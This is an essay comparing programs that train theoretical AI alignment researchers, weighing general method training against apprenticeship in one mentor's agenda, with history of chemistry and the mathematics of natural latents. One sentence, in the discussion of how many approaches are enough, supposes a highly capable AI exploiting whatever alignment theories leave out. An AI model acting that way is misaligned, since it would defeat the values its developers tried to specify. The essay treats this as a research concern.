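# Teaching General Research Method or Apprenticing Researchers in One Agenda: Training for Theoretical AI Alignment

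## Two ways to train a researcher in alignment theory

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Much of the research consists of experiments in which people train or probe a model and measure what it does. Theoretical alignment, also called conceptual alignment, relies mainly on concepts and mathematics. Its researchers ask what would have to be true of a system, including one that nobody has built yet, for it to pursue the intended goals. One idea that newcomers learn early is that a system trained with rewards based on some signal need not have that signal as its goal. Experiments on today's models cannot settle how far this will hold for much more capable ones, so theorists try to work it out in general.

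Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that seeks a mathematical account of agents, their goals and their beliefs. An agent here is anything that makes consistent decisions and seems to act towards goals. MATS's *Agent Foundations*, a page for applicants to a program that pairs newcomers with established researchers as mentors, asks whether people can describe such systems mathematically and then build ones that are provably aligned. In a written dialogue about how to strengthen the field, the researchers Ammann, Alexander and mattmacdermott use "agent foundations" broadly, for conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. They distinguish this from an older style, typical of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that drew on decision theory and logic.

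One example of a result is a theorem by Richens and colleagues, which shows that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that achieves every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct the whole environment. As a follow-up, Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, suggests finding a more plausible set of goals for which the same conclusion holds (*Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, 2025).

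Newcomers usually encounter problems in alignment theory as part of a research agenda, a set of linked problems, definitions and methods that one researcher or group treats as a path to a solution. The goal of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power, and it uses tools from computational learning theory and neighbouring fields. One part of it, infra-Bayesianism, is a theory of decision and learning that represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions. John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda starts from the guess that many different minds converge on the same high-level concepts. Someone who knows one of these agendas well may have little idea how to begin on the other.

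When people in theoretical alignment call their field pre-paradigmatic, they mean roughly that its members do not yet agree on which problems matter, which methods apply or what a solution would look like. The term goes back to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that the members of a mature science share a paradigm and so agree on these things. The lack of agreement affects how the field can be taught. In *About this wiki*, an introduction to Dovetail's ideas, the group's leader, Altair, says the ideas resist a clear linear outline because agent foundations is pre-paradigmatic and interdisciplinary. Altair wrote a web of linked pages instead.

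The people who run training programs mostly agree that the field is pre-paradigmatic but draw opposite conclusions about how to train newcomers. In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), the organisers of MATS, then in its second round, argued that such a field should back many agendas at once so that they do not all fail together, but that each newcomer should normally spend the first few months on an established mentor's agenda. In *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar for newcomers, argue that newcomers should not settle into a framework too early because the field is pre-paradigmatic.

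### What trainees learn and who picks the question

Method training teaches trainees to generate, formalise, test and criticise research ideas, using questions they choose themselves. In an agenda apprenticeship, trainees work within one agenda under someone who leads it and supplies the questions. The two approaches differ in what the trainee learns (general method or one framework) and in who picks the research question (trainee or mentor), but one difference can occur without the other. A teacher may set every exercise while teaching a skill that applies to any problem, and the leader of an agenda may let newcomers find their own problems within it.

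Refine is the clearest example of method training. Adam Shimi ran it in 2022 at Conjecture, an alignment company. Its five participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how alignment researchers gain knowledge. For the next ten weeks, they repeatedly proposed an idea, discussed its assumptions and failings with Shimi, and wrote it up or developed it further. Shimi wanted to keep them from absorbing a specialist mentor's "ontological commitments", the mentor's assumptions about what the problem consists of.

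Kosoy's stream at MATS is at the other end. Streams are small programs within MATS, which its *Summer 2022* describes as organised around a research agenda and led by one or more mentors. Applicants to Kosoy's stream answer mathematical problems to get in. MATS tells them that Kosoy then offers a weekly group video call, a shared Slack workspace and detailed comments on drafts. Trainees have some say in their research question, within limits. When Kosoy recruited for another program, PIBBSS, in 2026, the terms required fellows to choose from Kosoy's list of projects, which would be comparable in complexity to those of Kosoy's earlier MATS scholars.

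| Program | Dates | Length | Cohort | What trainees learn | Who picks the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | August–October 2022 | 3 months | 5 | General method | Trainee |
| AFFINE | 28 April–28 May 2026 | 1 month | 30 | The alignment problem as a whole, and how to frame it | Trainee, with no project due |
| PIBBSS | Every year since 2022 | About 3 months | 18 in 2023; about 20 now | AI risk, alongside the fellow's own discipline | Usually fellow and mentor together |
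| Wentworth's MATS stream | Late 2022 | 6 weeks of workshops | Not stated | General method | Wentworth for exercises, trainee for plans |
| Kosoy's MATS stream | From winter 2022–23 | 10–12 weeks in MATS's present format | Not stated | Learning-theoretic agenda | Mentor, through a list |
| Dovetail | From late 2024 | 3 months plus 4 at first; later 10 weeks, some extended to a year | 4 at first; 4–6 planned for 2025 | Dovetail's agenda | Fellow, within the agenda |

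The two MATS rows lack a headcount because MATS gives its figures by cohort, such as 31 fellows and 7 mentors in summer 2022. Kosoy joined the mentors for the following round, who also included Wentworth (*SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, 2022).

Four of the six programs fit neither definition neatly. Dovetail is the most instructive of them, because Altair wanted one agenda to define the group but let the fellows choose their own problems. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* says that the first four fellows mostly worked on whatever interested them most, and ended up with four different projects. As a result, they collaborated less, and Altair found their work harder to follow and could help them less. Altair later thought that some of them would have been equally happy on other projects, which could have brought people together. Altair had already narrowed the choice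 by turning down applicants whose interests lay too far from the agenda. Fellows could still choose in 2025, when the advertisement listed possible projects but also invited other proposals within the group's research program. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists five fellows from the winter of 2025–26 and a topic for each. One of them, Santiago Cifuentes, extended the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that do not act deterministically and to environments that they can only partly observe.

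Wentworth had a research agenda to pass on but mostly taught other things. A trainee named Rohan describes the workshops in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. They met online four days a week, usually for about an hour. Trainees looked for flaws in alignment proposals and ways experiments can mislead, and turned intuitive concepts into formal ones. Wentworth set these tasks, but in the last week the trainees formed their own groups, planned how they would contribute to alignment, and presented their plans for criticism. On the first axis, this is method training. On the second, the choice of what to work on moves from the mentor to the trainee.

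PIBBSS is hard to place at any single point between the two approaches. It recruits mainly PhD students and postdocs from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, so its fellows already have a method, and the program adds reading on AI risk and a mentor from alignment. Applicants for the round in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027 need no project in mind, since they develop one and find a mentor during the interviews, according to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* (2026). Fellows' independence can vary widely within a cohort. In 2023, Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the program, let a handful of the 18 fellows pursue their own research without a mentor, after setting a fairly high bar for it. Those fellows had about as much freedom as participants in Refine, whereas a fellow who joins PIBBSS to work with Kosoy is effectively an apprentice.

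AFFINE raises a different difficulty because its organisers did not want research output. They told participants not to attempt anything they could make significant headway on in a month. *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* states that the purpose was to give newcomers a deep understanding of some large pieces of the problem, which is partly knowledge and only partly method. AFFINE still belongs nearer to Refine than to Kosoy's stream, because its organisers most want to develop the skill of finding and stating the right questions, and because participants largely decided what to study and with whom. Kosoy was also a mentor at AFFINE, which is a reason not to read the table as dividing people into two camps.

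The organisers of MATS did not mean apprenticeship to be permanent either. They wanted scholars to eventually pursue original agendas and mentor others, and thought that working on a mentor's agenda was the quickest way to get them there. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the order of training. Shimi worried that newcomers who start inside an agenda will find it hard to see the problem in any other way afterwards, while MATS was betting that they would be able to.

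### What it means to last

The test here is whether a program produces durable researchers, meaning former trainees who still do alignment research two or more years later. Participant satisfaction is not enough, because people can like a program that has no effect on the field. This definition is the most lenient of three grades, staying in alignment, and it includes someone who trained in theory and now runs experiments on language models. Staying in theory is stricter and requires that the person's research still consists mainly of concepts and mathematics. The strictest grade is leading a line of work, which requires that the former trainee sets the problems and other people build on the results. The line of work may be part of someone else's agenda, because requiring a new agenda would exclude nearly every successful apprentice by definition.

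The verdict depends largely on which grade one picks. Refine existed to produce new research directions, so a former participant with a steady job working on someone else's experiments counts as staying in alignment but is not the result Shimi wanted. Kosoy has a stock of open problems and wants more mathematicians working on them. A former scholar who spends five years proving theorems for that agenda, without opening a direction of their own, would be a clear success to Kosoy but would miss the strictest grade.

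Lists of where alumni went are a poor guide to how well a programme trains alignment theorists. PIBBSS has more than 73 alumni and advertises that some have gone on to Anthropic, Oxford, Harvard, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute, but readers can't tell from an employer's name whether someone does alignment research there, let alone theory. It would also be odd to count everyone who doesn't go into research as a dropout, because several AFFINE participants wanted to work in governance or public communication from the start, and the organisers now intend to invite such people deliberately.

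Small cohorts and recent dates limit the evidence further. Refine's cohort had only five people, and Dovetail's first had four. Nobody from AFFINE can meet even the lenient grade before May 2028, and Dovetail's first fellows will not reach the two-year mark until 2027. For now, the comparison must rely mostly on people who trained from 2022 to 2024.

### Few mentors and slow feedback

Alignment theory has too few supervisors for newcomers to try both kinds of training and see which suits them. The MATS organisers named mentor time as their limiting constraint in 2022, and preferred to risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. AFFINE's organisers also think there are too few truly good mentors, and built an app through which participants could offer to explain topics to one another. AFFINE still had about nineteen mentors for thirty participants, though several came only for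 part of the month. Nora and Dusan think fellows who work alone can partly ease the shortage. In the dialogue with Ammann and colleagues, mattmacdermott describes a large pool of junior people who have read plenty about alignment but have no mentor, and suggests sending them to assist senior academics in other fields. The juniors would contribute their knowledge of alignment to the academics' research experience.

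Training newcomers in a mentor's own agenda takes less of this scarce time than supervising them on their own questions. A mentor who supplies the question already knows the definitions, the likely dead ends and what would count as progress, and can often spot a mistake quickly. The mentor may also get useful research assistance, as MATS expected from its scholars. Someone who supervises trainees with their own questions has to learn each question first, and Altair was already struggling to keep up with four. But if every newcomer joins an existing agenda, the field can explore only as many directions as it has people able to lead one.

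An experimental project can go from hypothesis to trained model to paper within three months, as Altair notes, but agent foundations research seems to take longer to yield anything useful and communicable. Altair's first fellows spent most of their three months getting up to speed. According to the 2025 advertisement, that stage takes about six weeks, and results in the group's area tend to take longer than the program's ten weeks. Most of the programs in the table therefore end before anyone can tell whether a trainee's question was a good one.

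Whole agendas take longer still to judge. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of Refine's five participants and one of the three in the dialogue, thinks that much scientific progress comes from small groups that build up very specific knowledge over long periods, and that outsiders usually cannot see what such a group has achieved. Gietelink Oldenziel adds that there are many false prophets, and recommends that funders bet on a broad range of highly specific projects. A newcomer cannot spread a career across projects as a funder spreads money, and has to decide whether to trust the mentor's judgement or their own years before there is much evidence about either.

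## The case for teaching people to find their own directions

Adam Shimi's case for method training starts from the view that none of the current approaches to alignment appeared to yield a full solution, which was more worrying if advanced AI was near. Shimi wrote this in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), published shortly before Refine began. Shimi thought the field needed many more people attacking the problem from different angles, and that existing programs could not supply them because they taught newcomers to see the problem as their mentors did.

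### Productive mistakes

Even if no approach works yet, the same people could try to repair the best one instead of looking for more. Shimi's case for variety rests on a claim about how science advances. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi, 2022) argues that a single correct insight rarely solves a hard problem. Researchers propose ideas that are mostly wrong, and later researchers find that some of these contained part of the answer. The phrase "productive mistakes" comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who recalled that his friend Yutaka Taniyama was good at making "many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Shimura tried to imitate him and found that good mistakes are hard to make. Andrew Wiles later proved enough of a conjecture named after the two friends to settle Fermat's last theorem.

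Shimi's other examples include Copernicus, whose model at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, and Einstein, who drew on many failed attempts to reconcile mechanics with electromagnetism. Henri Poincaré had made one of those attempts and was, in Shimi's opinion, the better mathematician. Shimi concluded that a field needs new ways of looking at a problem more than it needs raw ability. Each approach turns up less evidence over time, so someone with a new one can contribute more than another strong researcher using an old one. Shimi accepted that most of the new ideas would be garbage.

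Shimi judged existing agendas in the same way. Shimi worried that infra-Bayesianism does not address how to infer human values and that its generality makes it hard to share, but thought it looked promising for cases where the true environment is not among a learner's initial hypotheses. Shimi was unsure whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, but thought Wentworth's work had changed how people think about the fragility of human values. Shimi wanted more work on both agendas, so the complaint was only that the field had too few agendas.

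Shimi named three things that keep the number down. The first is the ontological commitments that trainees pick up from their mentors. The second is the false belief that newcomers must know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Shimi thought that a lot of good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics, whereas Kosoy, who sets applicants mathematical problems, selects on nearly the opposite principle. The third is that newcomers who start on their own get almost no feedback, because even established researchers get little on the field's main online forum and newcomers usually know nobody they could ask.

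The remedy was a generalist mentor who could "see value and issues in almost all approaches". A generalist could tell newcomers where an idea was weak without recruiting them to an agenda, and would save the few specialists time.

### The history Shimi relied on

For the historical premise, Shimi pointed readers to two chapters of *Is Water H2O?* (2012) by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge. One of them, *Electrolysis*, begins with a puzzle from 1800, when William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle passed a current from the newly invented battery through water. Hydrogen appeared at one wire and oxygen at the other, nearly two inches away. If electricity was splitting particles of water, why did the two parts of a particle appear so far apart?

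Johann Wilhelm Ritter answered that water was an element and was not splitting. He thought it formed hydrogen by combining with negative electricity and oxygen by combining with positive electricity. In *Is Water H₂O?*, the philosopher Granados Mateo notes that this reading has the advantage that each gas forms where it appears. Theodor von Grotthuss kept water as a compound and imagined a chain of molecules between the wires, each passing a part to its neighbour. Electrochemistry made progress even though chemists did not agree on an answer until the ionic theory emerged in the last years of the century.

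The other chapter, *HO or H2O?*, describes a circular problem that chemists had to solve. They needed the formula for water to find the atomic weights of hydrogen and oxygen, and they needed the atomic weights to find the formula. In modern figures, water contains eight times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight, so an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if the formula is HO, and 16 times as much if it is H2O. John Dalton chose HO, and chemists took about fifty years to settle on H2O.

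During that time, chemists worked in at least five different systems, according to *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism* (Chang, 2016). Some derived atomic weights only from the weights in which substances combine. Others explained chemical bonds by electrical attraction, measured the volumes of gases, classified organic molecules by which atoms could replace which, or tried to work out the molecules' shapes. By the 1860s the concept of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, had allowed chemists to join the last three systems and agree on the formula.

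Shimi therefore reported Chang fairly. In both episodes, partial and conflicting approaches each contributed something, and the eventual answer drew on more than one of them. Other scholars dispute parts of Chang's account without overturning this point. Schummer (2013), in *Book Review*, finds the division into five systems exaggerated but agrees that the competition was fruitful. *The Determination of Atomic Weights* gives much more credit than Chang does to Stanislao Cannizzaro, who brought the chemical evidence together in 1858, but three separate hypotheses had guided the earlier work. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, objects to a chapter that Shimi did not cite, in which Chang says chemists should have kept the older phlogiston theory alongside Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory, which displaced it. Kusch replies that they had overwhelmingly good reasons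 to side with Lavoisier, a reminder that a field can also lose by keeping its options open too long.

The history is less helpful to Refine in other respects. Chang's electrochemists disagreed about theory but shared experiments that anyone could repeat, and the experimental side of the field became stable and standardised despite this disagreement. In the case of atoms, Chang mainly credits operationalisation, in which chemists found laboratory procedures, such as weighing and counting, that gave the word "atom" a definite use. Without this, atomic theories would have remained hypotheses. Alignment theorists have no equivalent way to test claims about systems that nobody has built. They can check one another's proofs, but a proof does not show that its definitions fit a future AI. Variety may help less where researchers cannot easily tell which part of a mistake was productive.

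Chang is also defending something more developed than a newcomer's idea. A "system of practice" in Chang's sense is a coherent set of activities with its own aims, which groups of chemists built up over years. Chang favours creating new alternatives, but argues mostly for preserving established ones and letting them interact. A supporter of Kosoy's stream could cite this argument just as fairly, because an agenda with one leader and no apprentices is likely to die out.

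The work was also slow, taking roughly fifty years for the formula of water and a century for electrolysis. Shimi thought alignment researchers might have five to fifteen years. Shimi recognized this difficulty and answered that researchers should find out what slowed science down in the past and remove it. This became part of the reason Refine's curriculum included the history and philosophy of science.

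### How Refine was meant to work

Refine was modeled on startup incubators such as Y Combinator, which help founders develop their own companies. Shimi selected participants first for resourcefulness, second for access to "weird and different" ideas, and third for understanding of the alignment problem. Two of the five participants already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for the program. It covered participants' housing and travel and gave them a stipend so that they could work full time, first in France and then in London.

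Before they arrived, participants were to read five posts by researchers with very different views of the problem. The posts included Wentworth on why agent foundations matters, Paul Christiano on research method and Andrew Critch on failures that involve many AI systems at once. The first week covered models of scientific progress, including productive mistakes and the case for pluralism. The second covered why it is hard to gain knowledge about alignment, with a map of existing conceptual research and an abstract description of the problem that Shimi called "unbounded atomic optimization".

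In each round of the next ten weeks, Shimi and each participant discussed the participant's idea and what was interesting about its failings, then either closed the idea or kept it open. They closed it if it was irrelevant, if it was relevant but not a priority, or if neither of them could see a clear way to improve or extend it. The participant then wrote it up and started on a new one. If the idea stayed open, the next round began from the directions that the questioning had suggested, so an idea could change a good deal in a few weeks without anyone deciding to abandon it.

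Shimi also worried about how constant judgement would affect people whose work might show no results for years. The plan was to evaluate participants at selection and again in the post-mortem, and in between to think only about how to help them. That seems hard to maintain completely, because telling someone that an idea is irrelevant is an evaluation, even when it is done kindly.

A generalist can answer many of the questions in the loop, because they do not require deep technical knowledge. Someone who has read widely can notice that a proposal assumes its own conclusion, or that it solves a problem unrelated to the danger from advanced AI. Shimi's remarks on infra-Bayesianism are of this kind, and he did not need to be able to prove its theorems to make them. Deciding that an idea has no clear extension can require more technical knowledge. A mathematician may see at once that a vague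 proposal is a special case of something known, or that a small change in a definition would make it work. A generalist who misses this will close the idea too early or let the participant spend weeks on a dead end.

Chang's history partly supports Shimi here. Amedeo Avogadro reached the formula H2O by supposing that hydrogen and oxygen gases consist of paired atoms. Chemists who explained bonding by electrical attraction found paired atoms especially hard to accept, because two atoms of the same kind should repel each other. These specialists rejected a good idea because of their own system's assumptions, as Shimi feared specialist mentors would. But in Chang's account, chemists settled on H2O only after others had developed reliable ways to count atoms in substitution reactions. A generalist might have kept Avogadro's idea open but could hardly have developed those methods.

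Refine still involved specialists at the end of the program. Kosoy, Wentworth, Steve Byrnes, Evan Hubinger and Ramana Kumar agreed to look at the work of at least some participants then and say whether it excited them. Waiting until the end protected the participants from the specialists' assumptions while the ideas were forming, but it also meant that the specialists' technical criticism would come too late to act on during the program. Shimi was also the only generalist mentor Conjecture had available, so all five participants' attempts at variety depended on one person's sense of what was relevant.

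### AFFINE and the pressure to produce

Four years later, the organisers of AFFINE made a related argument that mainly blamed deadlines. They argue that researchers have not yet stated the core problems of alignment satisfactorily, and lack good concepts even for things like minds and values. Funding and status go to work whose merit outsiders can readily see, and most training programs expect such work within months. The organisers think that in an unsettled field, the only predictable way to produce it that quickly is to accept someone else's framing of the problem and solve a puzzle within it. As a result, people who might have done foundational work end up on smaller problems that other sciences already have the language to describe.

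This argument counts against Refine as well as MATS. Refine imposed no agenda on its participants, but they were supposed to write up every idea they closed, and they held their first blog post day on 13 August 2022, less than two weeks into the program. Even without a mentor, a person can adopt a frame too early because it gives them something to write in time for a deadline.

AFFINE therefore removed the deadline for both the month and any longer stay. According to its call for applications, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, the organisers planned to invite about ten people to stay for a year if they could find the money, and did not expect promising new results from that year either. They intended to choose these people partly for how well they helped others learn.

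The seminar took place at Hostačov, a rural chateau near Prague. The organisers listed concepts that had a good chance of mattering for the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Participants would read about a concept, think about it, discuss it and then teach it to someone else, usually one to one. The app for offering explanations also held the reading materials. Participants could use it to find one of the other twenty-nine to teach them about, for example, a proposal for limiting how hard an AI optimises. Talks included Ihor Kendiukhov's on problems with expected utility theory and Abram Demski's on the ways a measure can fail once people or machines optimise for it. The schedule proposed in the call was about eight hours of work a day with weekends off.

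Peer teaching made up for the shortage of mentors. The organisers also thought that close supervision discourages the independence they wanted participants to develop, and that explaining a topic forces people to reorganise how they understand it. However, beginners may teach one another mistakes. Mentors were available to catch some of these, but AFFINE later preferred fewer scheduled sessions and more free time at the whiteboard, which would leave more to the participants.

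Participants kept trying to produce output even after the requirement was removed. They did not believe that nobody was judging their output, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. About halfway through, the organisers called a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop, because far too much effort was going into presentable output. One participant had never heard of another event doing this. The organisers concluded that stating the goal outright worked better than designing subtle incentives, and they want the next seminar to open with a clearer mission and an account of the hard problems. The episode supports their diagnosis to some extent. If people chase output in a program that asks for none, the pressure is presumably much stronger in one that ends with a public presentation. The episode also shows that getting people to explore freely took a lot of direction.

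### Teaching without a frame

Neither program was free of ontological commitments, and probably none could be. Shimi criticised AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used introductory course, for being strongly influenced by the commitments of Richard Ngo, who designed its curriculum. One could make the same complaint about Refine. Its participants spent their first two weeks on productive mistakes, epistemological vigilance and unbounded atomic optimisation, all Shimi's own themes. Shimi said openly that the aim was to bias people towards the core questions while leaving them room to innovate. AFFINE's organisers hold that the real problem is aligning superintelligence and that most current work avoids it. They told participants not to do anything empirical, which an experimentalist would call a restrictive frame.

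Shimi would probably reply that commitments differ in how much they rule out. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi says that the researchers behind all the approaches it discusses understand certain basic ideas, such as that very different goals can lead an AI to seek the same resources, and that a small error in specifying human values could have terrible results. People who accept all this can still work on infra-Bayesianism, on neuroscience or on competition between AI systems. Someone who has spent a year learning to express every problem in infra-Bayesian terms has fewer next steps to choose from. This seems right, but it makes the claim one of degree rather than an absolute one. Method training still passes on assumptions, though they are fewer and more general.

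Even a generalist may easily overlook an assumption that every approach shares. In the comments on *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, a colleague of Shimi's objected that the whole community starts from the belief that alignment is solvable. The commenter wanted at least a few people to try to prove that it is not, as Kurt Gödel had shown that mathematicians could not have the complete and consistent system they were looking for. Shimi replied that impossibility arguments were welcome, but the essay had not mentioned them, even though it was devoted to variety.

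### From a beginner's idea to an agenda

Shimi wanted more approaches in the field, and Refine tried to produce them by getting more ideas from newcomers. A newcomer's idea becomes a new approach only if it survives criticism, its author keeps working on it after the stipend ends, and other people eventually find it worth building on. Refine's ten weeks dealt mainly with the criticism. It also offered help with grant applications and introduced participants to established researchers, which was meant to start the other two steps. The design assumed that a shortage of initial ideas was the main obstacle to new approaches.

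This is open to doubt, because the approaches Shimi praised in 2022 came mostly from people who had already spent years on alignment, and their variety seems to owe a lot to how long each person had followed one line of thought. Two beginners who each have ten new ideas in ten weeks may produce less lasting variety than one person who works on a single odd idea for five years. But if apprenticeship permanently narrows people, a field that trains everyone this way will eventually have fewer people who found agendas. The programs' designs cannot show which effect is larger.

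Another reader, commenting on Shimi's essay, objected that success probably does go with a variety of approaches, but that it does not follow that one should aim for variety. Ideally, many people would think carefully about the problem and arrive at different approaches. If a program pushes them to be different, they may give up careful thought too soon and produce "a lot of wacky approaches". The reader admitted to having done this at times, but still supported having places where people could develop new ideas, because working on existing ones was so much easier.

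The same discussion raised a problem with the historical examples. Many great ideas looked like garbage at first, but so did many bad ideas, and historians mostly write about the great ones. A mentor would need to know whether the two looked different at the time. Alignment researchers also need to solve one particular problem, so it doesn't help them that a strange idea may one day solve some other important one. Shimi's loop partly addressed this by repeating the question of relevance, though it relies on the mentor being able to judge relevance.

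### How many approaches are enough

The sharpest disagreement with Shimi came from Roman Leventov, a software engineer turned alignment researcher who wanted newcomers to learn more of the same philosophy of science. Leventov wrote *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* between the program's winter 2022–23 and summer 2023 rounds. Leventov argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at philosophy of science and research strategy, because the field is pre-paradigmatic and, unlike researchers in AI companies, they usually cannot correct themselves through rapid experiments. Universities expect students to pick up these skills from their advisers "by osmosis". Leventov thought this worked poorly even over several years, because it depends on how good the adviser is, and would work worse in a program that lasts months. Leventov found only two seminars on such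 matters in the previous round, a debate about investment in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and a class on technical writing, and asked for many more.

Ryan Kidd, who directed MATS, replied that the program already did much of this. MATS wanted scholars to develop breadth, depth and originality. In the latest round it had held workshops on breaking problems down and choosing a strategy, and separate staff had met scholars one to one to discuss research strategy and help those who were stuck. It planned further workshops on originality for the summer. Leventov welcomed this and said it had not been visible from outside. Shimi's description of MATS as an "accelerated PhD" therefore seems a little too simple, at least for the rounds after 2022, because scholars who worked on a mentor's agenda also got some method training from other people.

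Leventov then disagreed with Shimi's statement that the field needed far more conceptual approaches. Given limited resources and little time, Leventov thought it best to develop five to seven, or perhaps fewer. Leventov argued that developers should apply several theories of alignment to an AI at once, each of which captures part of what people value. More than three or four sound theories would together cover almost all of it, and it would not matter much which ones developers chose. Leventov favored putting most of the effort into approaches that already had momentum, because people would use those. Leventov welcomed originality elsewhere, for example in security and in governance after the arrival of advanced AI.

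Kidd's answer fell between the two. MATS did not try to maximise originality, but Kidd saw some chance that alignment would need radically new paradigms, beyond a combination of today's training and oversight methods. Kidd also worried that approaches based on making AI more human would produce systems too weak to compete with unaligned ones. Leventov gave about a 10 per cent chance that this concern was valid, and thought changing economic incentives and the infrastructure of the internet would be a better way to address it.

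Shimi and Leventov disagree about whether combining the existing approaches would leave a serious gap. Shimi said that the approaches did not appear sufficient, but offered no argument that they would fail together, and the chemistry examples describe partial approaches that succeeded in combination. Leventov's estimate also has a weakness, because it treats coverage as additive. If a highly capable AI can exploit whatever the theories leave out, covering 95 per cent of human values could be little better than covering half, and one missing idea might matter more than all the refinements to existing ones. Neither had evidence in 2023 that could settle the question.

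The letter separates learning research method from finding one's own direction, which Shimi had joined. Leventov wanted newcomers to study scientific method so that they could judge existing theories and choose well among them, which is useful even if the field never needs another agenda. A program could follow that advice by teaching trainees method thoroughly and then sending most of them to work for someone like Kosoy.

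## General research skills taught by the founder of an agenda

John Wentworth trained two groups of newcomers through MATS in 2022, one in the summer and one late in the year. Both groups spent most of their training on general exercises, although Wentworth could have used the program to recruit people to the natural abstractions agenda. Wentworth was testing ideas about how to produce strong researchers, and *MATS Models* describes the summer's methods as "current best guesses".

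### The agenda Wentworth could have taught

Wentworth came to abstraction through a puzzle about agents. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an AXRP podcast interview from May 2022, he starts with the bacterium *E. coli*. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but their models contain only chemical reactions, and nobody has a general way to infer a goal or a picture of the world from the reactions. Neural networks raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

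Calling part of the world an agent requires a boundary between it and everything else, and physics does not determine where that boundary is. Wentworth concluded that an agent is an abstraction, a high-level summary that leaves out most of the detail, and that developing a theory of abstraction first would probably be a faster way to reach a theory of agents.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds converge on the same abstractions, that people mostly use these abstractions too, and that the abstractions consist mainly of information that still matters far away, since most details of a small piece of the world make no difference at a distance. If this is right, researchers should be able to find familiar concepts inside a neural network. It should also be easier to specify what people value, because people care about things like trees and windows and hardly at all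 about quantum fields.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a precise form. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Given two observed parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). The parts are independent given Λ, so someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other.
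- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Someone who sees either part alone can work out Λ.

In practice, both conditions usually hold only approximately. The entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ) measures the error in redundancy, as the bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after seeing one part. For example, a small region of a gas at equilibrium is enough to estimate the gas's temperature, and regions some distance apart are close to independent once the temperature is known.

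Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and someone who does not know this flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Each batch will contain about 600 heads, with a typical error of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15, so either batch alone gives the bias to within about 0.015. If the first has 590 heads and the second 612, the estimates are 0.590 and 0.612. The bias, stated to a sensible precision, is therefore approximately redundant. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses a similar example with a die.

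The coin's bias also mediates between the two batches. Someone who has seen 590 heads in the first batch and knows nothing else about the coin should expect about 590 in the second, but someone who already knows that the bias is 0.6 should expect 600 whatever happened in the first.

Many other facts about the flips meet only one of the conditions. Either batch will almost certainly reveal that the coin favours heads, but knowing only this does not make the batches independent, because the first would still help predict the number of heads in the second. A complete record of the first batch trivially makes them independent, but nobody could reconstruct that record from the second batch.

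In the main theorem, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both parts but may explain the link between them with different latents. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural. If it is natural, both parts contain it, and anything the two parts share must pass through Bob's latent, so his latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob could choose either the first part or the second as his latent. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if each part alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

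The theorem also allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol knows nothing about a coin's bias and finds the median result, heads or tails, of a batch of 1,000 flips. Someone who saw only a second batch would have, on average, just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median. It follows that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the chance that the coin is close to fair.

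The result might matter for alignment because Alice could be a person and Bob an AI. However, the result assumes that they agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they observe, and a natural latent does not exist for every pair of observations. The proof does not establish how many human concepts qualify as natural latents, which is an empirical question.

The paper came out three years after the training. Under the telephone theorem, Wentworth's core result in 2022, information can matter over a long distance only if it survives almost perfectly as it spreads. None of the workshops Rohan describes in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* taught this theorem or involved extending it.

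### Six weeks of exercises

The summer group had three weeks of training within a three-month program. The later group had six weeks, with many of the same exercises in a different order.

| Week | Subject | Main exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Finding disagreements about alignment; the alignment game tree; the hypercomputer; predicting where a ball will land after it rolls off a ramp |
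| 2 | Experiments | Analysing a small image classifier; finding ways that experiments in published papers might mislead |
| 3 | Writing | Prototypical examples; learning and explaining a mathematical topic slightly beyond one's grasp |
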